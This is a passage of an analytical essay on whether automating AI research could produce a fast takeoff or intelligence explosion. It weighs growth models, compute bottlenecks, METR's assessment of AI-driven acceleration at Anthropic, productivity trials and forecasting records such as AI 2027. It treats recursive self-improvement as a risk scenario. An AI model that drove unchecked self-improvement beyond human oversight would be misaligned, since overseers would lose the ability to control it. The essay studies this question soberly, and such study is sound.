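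People disagree about how far this extends, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out both sides. Davidson expects AI researchers to find ways of learning from much less data, and points out that people already do so. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. He thinks an AI that learned many digital skills this efficiently would need only a small amount of human data to move on to physical work.

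Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, replied that some of the data doesn't exist yet, because designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running enormous computer clusters depend on knowledge that people have never written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he expects that it would take months of recordings just to begin, and that the first attempt to use them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, said that expert labour already limits how quickly his company can work.

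Davidson's example shows that more efficient learning is possible, but not how soon AI researchers will achieve it. Reed's objection is stronger for chip factories than for software, where experts and automatic checks are readily available. Both could therefore be right, with AI research accelerating while the wait for data slows other fields. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that affect the economy. In their model, algorithms could improve faster and faster without much change in economic growth.

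### Tasks that resist automation

The tenfold limit in Thorstad's argument applies to a process in which engineers cannot speed up a tenth of the work. If AI gradually learns to do most of that tenth, so that people are needed for only 1% of the work, the limit rises to a hundredfold. How much automation can speed up research therefore depends on how quickly the share of work that only people can do shrinks, as well as how large it is at the start.

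*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a growth model to examine whether automated research would outrun diminishing returns. One parameter is how much more research AI can do with the same compute when technology improves by 1%. Another is how much that improvement shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do. By design, the model excludes shortages of compute for training and experiments, so even a favourable result would not show that an explosion can happen. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors found in 2026 that automating both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks remained difficult to automate, provided the automation happened quickly enough. But Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will slow research.

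Cunningham and colleagues think uneven automation is likely to produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the computation an AI system uses, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computation in that process, the system becomes only twice as efficient, and then progress stalls until someone improves the other. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, further work can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can easily check the results, so a few months of very rapid progress in those areas would be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

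### Long training runs

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, so automated researchers benefit from each small advance immediately. In practice, a developer has to train a new system first, and the longest training runs now take three months or more.

In many continuous models, efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date if *r* stays above 1. Ord proves that when the loop runs in separate steps, this can happen only if the time each trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. With a fixed generation time it can't happen, however much each system improves on the last, because only a finite number of steps fit into a finite period.

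The proof weakens the case for fast takeoff less than it may seem to. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite progress, and his step-by-step models still allow growth that keeps accelerating. But the steps can slow progress considerably. In the worked example with *r* at 1.5, if the AI systems doing the research improve only once every three months, efficiency rises 29-fold after 18 months, compared with about 900-fold in the continuous version. Reaching the tenfold pace takes about three years instead of one and a half.

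Developers could shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or by training new models more efficiently. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can produce an equally capable system in half the time or a more capable one in the same time, but not both. Chan and colleagues say they don't know how much these workarounds could help.

### The sceptical calculations of autumn 2026

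In a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his case is that AI is still far from doing research alone. OpenAI's models succeeded without help 80% of the time only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, while benchmarks suggested that the best models could handle tasks of several hours. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it would become a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

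Cunningham and colleagues reached a less pessimistic estimate in the same month. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate the current figure at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and think it has been rising. On a scale where 1 means the loop just sustains itself, their estimate is 0.6 and Naam's is between 0.1 and 0.2.

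Their estimate is sensitive to *r*, because the 15% threshold is inversely proportional to the returns to research. If returns were two-thirds higher than they assumed and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 9%. They call the calculation rough and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The loop can also be weak today even if *r* is high. In their model, the strength of the loop is *r* multiplied by the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% gain in software efficiency. After full automation, on the assumptions of the simple growth model, effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the strength is just *r*. While people still do much of the work, effort rises less. If *r* is 1.5 and a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.4% to research effort, the strength is 0.6. Naam's figure is therefore consistent with a high *r* if it describes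 research as it is now. If it is an estimate for full automation on the same measure of progress, *r* would have to be 0.1 to 0.2, which is below the lowest end of Ho and Whitfill's intervals.

That autumn, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also argued that an explosion was unlikely. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. They estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

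As with Thorstad's figures for chips, this does not settle whether the loop would fade. If total research effort triples and efficiency rises sixfold every year, each sixfold gain takes three times as much effort as the one before, yet *r* is about 1.6. A sceptic has to show that the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough to push *r* below 1, or that something else, such as compute, would limit research anyway.

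### Why similar data lead to opposite conclusions

The people on the two sides draw on overlapping evidence. Whitfill helped produce the estimates of *r* above 1, the compute adjustment that brings them below 1, and the study that found today's loop too weak. Much of the disagreement comes from choices that the data don't settle.

For example, Ho and Whitfill's result of 0.95 for OpenAI used efficiency growth of about threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, the highest of which is tenfold. Some cover initial training alone, and others cover the whole process of building a model. The table keeps OpenAI's inputs unchanged and varies only the rate of efficiency growth and whether a fixed stock of compute holds back automated research.

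| Yearly growth in efficiency | *r* if AI labour can make up for fixed compute | *r* if fixed compute has two-thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Sixfold | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Tenfold | 2.00 | 0.67 |

Someone who uses the sixfold figure will expect an explosion if they think clever researchers can manage with small experiments, but will expect progress to fade if they think compute keeps its weight. In this calculation, the assumption about compute matters more than the estimate of efficiency growth, because no estimate in the table brings the right-hand column up to 1. Other weights would give different results.

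Better measurements could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and counting the useful improvements each group finds. They also want to test how often methods that work in small models still work in large ones, though a full test might require a training run as large as today's largest. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers, and they want companies to publish the same breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues ask for.

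## What measurements inside AI companies show

Estimates of *r* are based on the history of research that people did largely without AI. Now that AI does part of the work, researchers can look for the feedback loop directly. If the loop is already operating, progress should speed up at the companies that use AI most, and by more than extra chips and staff can explain. A company's models could easily have kept improving at the old pace even while AI wrote most of the company's code.

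A speed-up caused by AI is therefore evidence for the loop, but much weaker evidence about whether takeoff will be fast or slow. Christiano, who predicted a slow takeoff, expected AI to be mediocre at AI research before it became great at it, so a modest early speed-up fits his view too. Such a speed-up counts most against the view that AI tools made no real difference to research.

### Trials with programmers

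In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls that the programmers nevertheless thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure is now only of historical interest. The programmers' misjudgement is still relevant because it shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

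METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. Programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably did speed people up and that the experiment missed much of the gain. Someone who expects a task to take an hour with AI and a week without it may refuse to risk having to do it by hand, so the experiment leaves out the largest savings. Kwa writes that programmers came to prefer working with AI so much that METR could no longer run such a trial.

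Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on people's beliefs, which can be mistaken. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. These answers could both be right if AI mostly helps people do more of their less important work. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that even the increase in value was that large.

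### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and Zvi quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The team interviewed about 15 key staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own surveys, and figures on training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

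METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of the team, but not all, agreed about the doubling.

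The trend in benchmark scores is the strongest part of the case. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models behind this estimate finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased. Anthropic's earlier published figure was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models. An outsider who could test only public models would have seen a weaker trend.

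METR inferred the cause partly by elimination. It reasoned that, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, a marked acceleration would be surprising and would require a large increase in some other input. It was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. AI labour had certainly increased, and the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

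The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace. If the true speed-up is only 1.3 times, the same 80% share means AI has added about a quarter of the old pace, which would still be a feedback loop, but a rather weak one.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. The finding is relevant to the dispute about compute, where Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations supported opposite conclusions. Even if METR is right about the next 12 months, though, a company with enough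 compute to double its pace may not have enough to go ten times as fast.

### Other explanations for the doubling

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up after starting behind the leading companies. METR accepts that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would inflate the comparison with later growth. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year in that period, when a normal year would have brought 14, and it now rises by 19, the pace is 1.9 times the old one but only about 1.4 times the normal one.

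A new method can also speed up progress without any automated research. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures that seemed to begin in 2024 with the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People could have made a similar advance in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI were important. If so, part of the doubling might fade once developers have exhausted the gains from that advance.

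Naam reports that Imas and Garicano attribute much of the recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though their analysis doesn't establish how much of it came from AI. METR's finding about training compute rules out only one of those inputs. METR's staff had data on several others, but most readers would want to see how they used that data.

It is hard to tell from industry-wide figures whether AI progress is accelerating, because a total can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives revenue as an example. OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster, even though neither company's growth rate had changed.

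These explanations mostly reduce AI's share of the speed-up and cast less doubt on the speed-up itself. METR may have overstated the speed-up too, though, because the index relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR also says its estimate may be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has at times understated how much new models could do in practice.

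### The evidence outsiders cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the removed material, and they did depend on it.

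Readers can see the report's conclusions but not the evidence that was removed from it. In uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. METR therefore thinks the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Readers can't redo the analysis or use the data to answer other questions, such as how well AI labour substitutes for experiment compute.

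There are decent reasons to trust METR. Kelvin Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. According to Zvi, the team had not expected to find much acceleration. METR also said publicly that Anthropic, its host, had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. But this is better evidence of METR's honesty than of its accuracy, since honest evaluators can still misread ambiguous data.

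Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the company's reasons for the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Naam calls them irresponsible and points out that OpenAI and Google have published data of their own.

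McCandlish's argument is strongest for research methods, which a competitor could copy. It seems weaker for aggregate figures, such as the breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues want companies to report. A second group of evaluators with the same access could test METR's interpretation without publishing anything a competitor could use. Until one does, any plan based on the 80% figure relies on a single organisation's expert opinion.

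### Twelvefold workers and a twofold company

The most dramatic figure in METR's assessment comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic employees. Users of the company's most capable model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

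AI can raise a programmer's productivity much more than it speeds up the whole project, because other steps still take as long as before. Suppose a project takes ten days of programming and then ten days of waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the project still takes almost 11 days instead of 20, which is about 1.85 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the project would only be twice as fast, because the experiment would still take ten days.

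A company that runs many projects at once could gain still less. Suppose its staff used to design eight experiments a week and its computers can run ten. If the staff now design 96, the company can run only ten, 25% more than before. Choosing the best ten of the 96 may well help a lot, but it probably won't make progress twelve times faster.

Kwa made a similar calculation from a firmer starting point. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI did not help with the rest. In a standard economic formula, an eightfold rise in an input with half the weight multiplies output by the square root of eight, so a researcher speeds up by a factor of about 2.8. Progress at the company also depends on compute, so Kwa used an estimate by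 Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, that gives labour 55% of the weight. Raising 2.8 to the power of 0.55 gives a speed-up of about 1.8 in the company's progress.

Kwa also considered the case where coding and other work must go together in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then free only half of a researcher's day, so the researcher could do twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would be impossible, so he infers that other work is not a strict bottleneck.

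That inference fails if much of the code is padding. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If we correct for this with a middle value and allow for AI helping less with important code, the researcher's speed-up falls to about 2. People may also use AI to write things nobody needed, or write more code because coding has become more fun. Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5, which would make the company about 1.7 times as fast on the same weights. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

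On those weights, a true twelvefold speed-up in everything researchers do would make the company about 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. So the staff are probably exaggerating, or thinking only of the parts of their job where AI helps most. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposes a stricter test for an earlier claim of fourfold productivity. Under this test, the claim is true only if Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI completely in exchange for every technical employee working four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood thought an effect that large was very unlikely.

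### Signs that AI is taking over research

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its available compute had also grown, and that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as these figures.

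Some other data are more informative about takeoff because they concern work that still needs people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced. A sharp fall in interventions on long tasks, or agents taking over the choice of what to research, would be better evidence about takeoff than a rise in agent time, which a company can double by running more agents even if the extra ones achieve nothing.

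Another approach compares what people and AI achieve for the same money. METR calls its version the expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and people would achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper than people only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spent $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run. The best two produced gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

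Newer models exist now, so those numbers probably understate what AI can currently do. But the measure is based on research results, which makes it more relevant to the growth model than lines of code or hours of agent time. If the horizon rose from thousands of dollars to millions, AI would be outperforming people on large research projects as well as small ones.

### Time horizons and their critics

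METR is best known for a different measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

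According to Naam, the stricter 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Measurement had been getting harder all year when METR published its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

The better AI gets, the harder it is to find tasks that show its limits. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model solves nearly every task, METR has very few failures from which to estimate the task length at which success would drop to 50%, and one or two more can change the estimate a great deal. Longer tasks also take more work to prepare. Timing five people on a 100-hour task takes 500 hours of skilled work. Open-ended research, the kind of work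 that matters most for takeoff, is also hard to grade automatically.

Critics object that even accurate horizons would not mean much. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus points out that a 50% success rate is a low standard for work that has to be reliable, and that the tasks are all in software. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial, since a computer marks them, mistakes rarely have consequences, and none require cooperation. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them in a biased way.

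METR agrees with much of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and its *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject about half of the agents' code that passes automatic tests. On reliability, METR replies that the 80% horizon, though shorter, has grown at a very similar rate to the 50% horizon.

Naam has the best evidence that the gap is large. In November he updated his September comparison with newer data, and he now puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to each task, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long.

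For takeoff speed, whether the gap is growing matters more than how large it is. If real horizons are 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons but double just as often, they are about five doublings behind. If each doubling took four months, the delay would be 20 months, which would not matter much to someone deciding whether to prepare. Naam argues that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Five months at one company is too short to establish a trend, but evidence of this kind could do the most to weaken the case for a fast takeoff.

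### How far a doubled pace is from a takeoff

Doubling the pace of progress fits ten years of it into five, but fitting ten years into six months would take 20 times the old pace. Nobody has reported anything close to that, and METR's estimate covers only one company. OpenAI's figures describe how its researchers work, not how fast its models improve, so they can't confirm the doubling.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and people are still doing the research with AI's help. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models. METR saw some signs that fully independent work by AI would soon play a larger part. Until it does, the time people need to choose experiments and interpret results limits how much faster research can go.

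The growth model shows why a doubling is compatible with both slow and fast takeoff. Let *s* be the strength of the feedback loop, on the scale where 1 means that it just sustains itself, and let *g* be the pace that growth in staff and chips would produce without the loop. Once the pace has settled down,

pace = g + s × pace, so pace = g / (1 − s)

If *s* is 0.5, progress eventually settles at twice the old pace. If *s* is 0.6, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, it settles at two and a half times the old pace. If *s* is above 1, the pace never settles, but it still has to double along the way.

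A single measurement of about 2 therefore can't show which of these is happening. Repeated measurements could, if they are precise enough. With an interval as wide as METR's, a rise from 2 to 2.5 over the next year would be hard to distinguish from chance, but a rise to 5 would be very hard to reconcile with a loop that soon levels off.

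## How far forecasts of takeoff can be trusted

Anyone who must plan before better measurements are available has to rely on a forecast. Almost every forecast of takeoff depends partly on informal argument, even when a computer model produces the final number, because people have to decide what goes into the model.

### Arguments with many steps

A case for fast takeoff usually assumes that AI will learn to do research without help, that returns to research effort will stay high, that computing power won't run short, that long training runs won't hold up progress, and that nobody will stop the process. If each of these five premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%, so someone can find every premise convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

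Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can also make a conclusion look less likely than it is, because the premises are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 75% chance that machines can easily take over AI research, and that each premise has a 96% chance of being true if they can and a 32% chance if they can't. Each premise is still 80% likely overall, but the probability that all five are true is 61%, compared with 33% if they were independent.

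The conclusion may be true even if the argument for it fails. MIRI made this point when it described self-improvement as only one route to very rapid progress. If there is a 33% chance that all five premises are true, and a 20% chance of a fast takeoff by some other route if any of them is false, the total probability of a fast takeoff is about 46%.

The result also depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. "AI learns to do research without help" could be split into three premises, about choosing problems, running experiments and judging results. This would raise the total from five premises to seven and, at 80% each, lower the probability from 33% to 21%, even though the argument makes the same claim. A critic could also divide the case against fast takeoff into five premises at 80% each and get 33%, but the two probabilities should add up to 100% because one of the two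 conclusions must be true.

A more careful forecaster asks how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true, then does the same for the opposite conclusion. This is a good way to find the weak steps in an argument, but the probabilities are still personal judgements.

### What forecasters and researchers expect

Putting a precise question to many people can improve on a single person's judgement. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two. Experts in AI forecasting said 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, said 8%, rising to 18% if AI could do month-long research projects better than people.

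Six years of progress in two is three times the normal pace, far short of a fast takeoff. Even assuming that AI beats people at month-long research projects, the superforecasters thought there was an 82% chance that the pace of progress would not triple. The disagreement is therefore probably more about whether capable AI is enough to speed up research than about how capable AI will become.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that make scientific discoveries on their own. They agreed much less about what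 would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

The sample is too small and too selective to show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The difference between the views of company and university researchers is also hard to interpret. Company researchers see evidence that academics don't, but people who already expect an explosion may be more likely to join those companies.

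The participants agreed most about the stage for which they already had some evidence, and disagreed about the takeoff itself. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable AI for internal use. If they are right, outside forecasters will have increasingly outdated information when the question of takeoff matters most.

### The Olympiad bet

A forecaster's track record can show whether to trust their judgement, but few forecasts about takeoff can be checked yet. The best-known test of the two main sides' forecasts is Christiano and Yudkowsky's early 2022 bet. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better.

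Yudkowsky's forecast was not much better than Christiano's. He had given an AI gold medal about twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. If AI had failed to win gold, that person's confidence in Christiano should have risen only from 50% to 52%. Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, so neither result would have discredited either of them.

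It is also very weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano had said that a win would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, but that concerns when it arrives, not how fast takeoff goes. A mathematics medal doesn't show whether AI can speed up AI research, or whether the economy will change before the most powerful systems arrive. People who expected a gradual rise in ability and people who expected a sudden one could both easily have predicted the medal.

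### Forecasts that were too slow, and a few that were too fast

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

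The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, found by its AI agents, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

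Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not have had large effects on employment or world output by now. So this record is a reason to expect AI's abilities to grow faster than forecasters say, but not to expect the economy to change faster. This difference matters to anyone who measures takeoff by world output, as Christiano did in 2018.

One of the faster forecasts can also be checked soon. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. AI's recent results in mathematics look like the start of what Anthropic described, but METR found in October that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models. Powerful AI will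 probably arrive somewhat later than Anthropic forecast.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast is more relevant to takeoff because it concerned the feedback loop itself. He expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but attributed only about 80% of the increase to AI. By that estimate, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, so AI sped up progress by about 1.7 times.

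That is still well above Greenblatt's range. But the low end of METR's estimate is a total speed-up of 1.3, which would make AI's part only about 1.23, within his range. His range was probably too low, but METR's measurement is not precise enough to be sure.

### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario with the most detailed record, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. That was the group's single most likely year, but their medians were later, so the common reading of the scenario as a prediction for 2027 is mistaken. One co-author suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one in five chance of things going at least that quickly.

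By August 2026 events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, according to the AI Futures Project's own grading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This is impressive for a scenario that was meant to be unusually fast, but the average covers large differences between predictions. The group had forecast annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. The scenario also had China bringing its AI companies together into a national project by mid-2026, but this had not happened.

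AI's speed-up of research, the measure most relevant to takeoff, was far behind most of the others in August. Three months later, the group calculated from METR's report that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Research could hardly have changed that much in three months, so most of the shift must have come from a new estimate of what was already happening. A scenario can therefore appear to be on or off track mainly because nobody has yet measured its most important part.

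### When the structure of a model decides the answer

Critics of the models behind *AI 2027* have complained that a model's assumed structure can largely determine its conclusion before anyone adds data. Forecasters may then argue at length about the exact values of inputs that barely affect the result.

METR's time horizon shows how this can happen. Suppose the horizon is one hour today, will next double in four months, and must reach 10,000 hours before AI can fully automate coding. That takes about 53 months if every doubling takes four months, and about 30 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If today's horizon is one minute instead, the date is about two years later with steady doublings but less than five months later with shrinking ones, because even an infinite number of shrinking doublings would take only 40 months. Assuming that the doublings shrink therefore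 makes the forecast much less sensitive to a sixtyfold error in the data.

The modellers have replied that their model does not assume an intelligence explosion. In the version that accompanied *AI 2027*, a substantial share of the simulations had no software-driven explosion, and one forecast gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive only after 2100. Anyone who disagreed with the inputs could change them and get a much lower probability of an explosion.

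This is a fair answer to the charge that the result was certain in advance. But it only partly answers the objection about structure, because every simulation, however extreme its inputs, uses the same equations and leaves out the same things. Until August 2026, for example, the group's model left out the delay from training new systems, and adding it made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The group acknowledged that it might have missed similar factors.

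Some of the assumptions behind takeoff forecasts have become easier to check. One of the newer methods starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers. In August Kokotajlo put this at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that coding would be fully automated when the figure reached 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the true figure in August was 1.2, the same method gives 33 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on data about the current speedup, and readers can see which numbers to dispute.

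The group combined this method with two others, which extrapolated revenue and time horizons. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, so they were less independent than they looked. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, got a 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 from the model, but lowered it to 60% to allow for things the model might be missing.

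### The revisions of November 2026

The group had already changed its forecasts several times. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. A few months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding to an earlier date, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

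The largest change came days after METR published its findings on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

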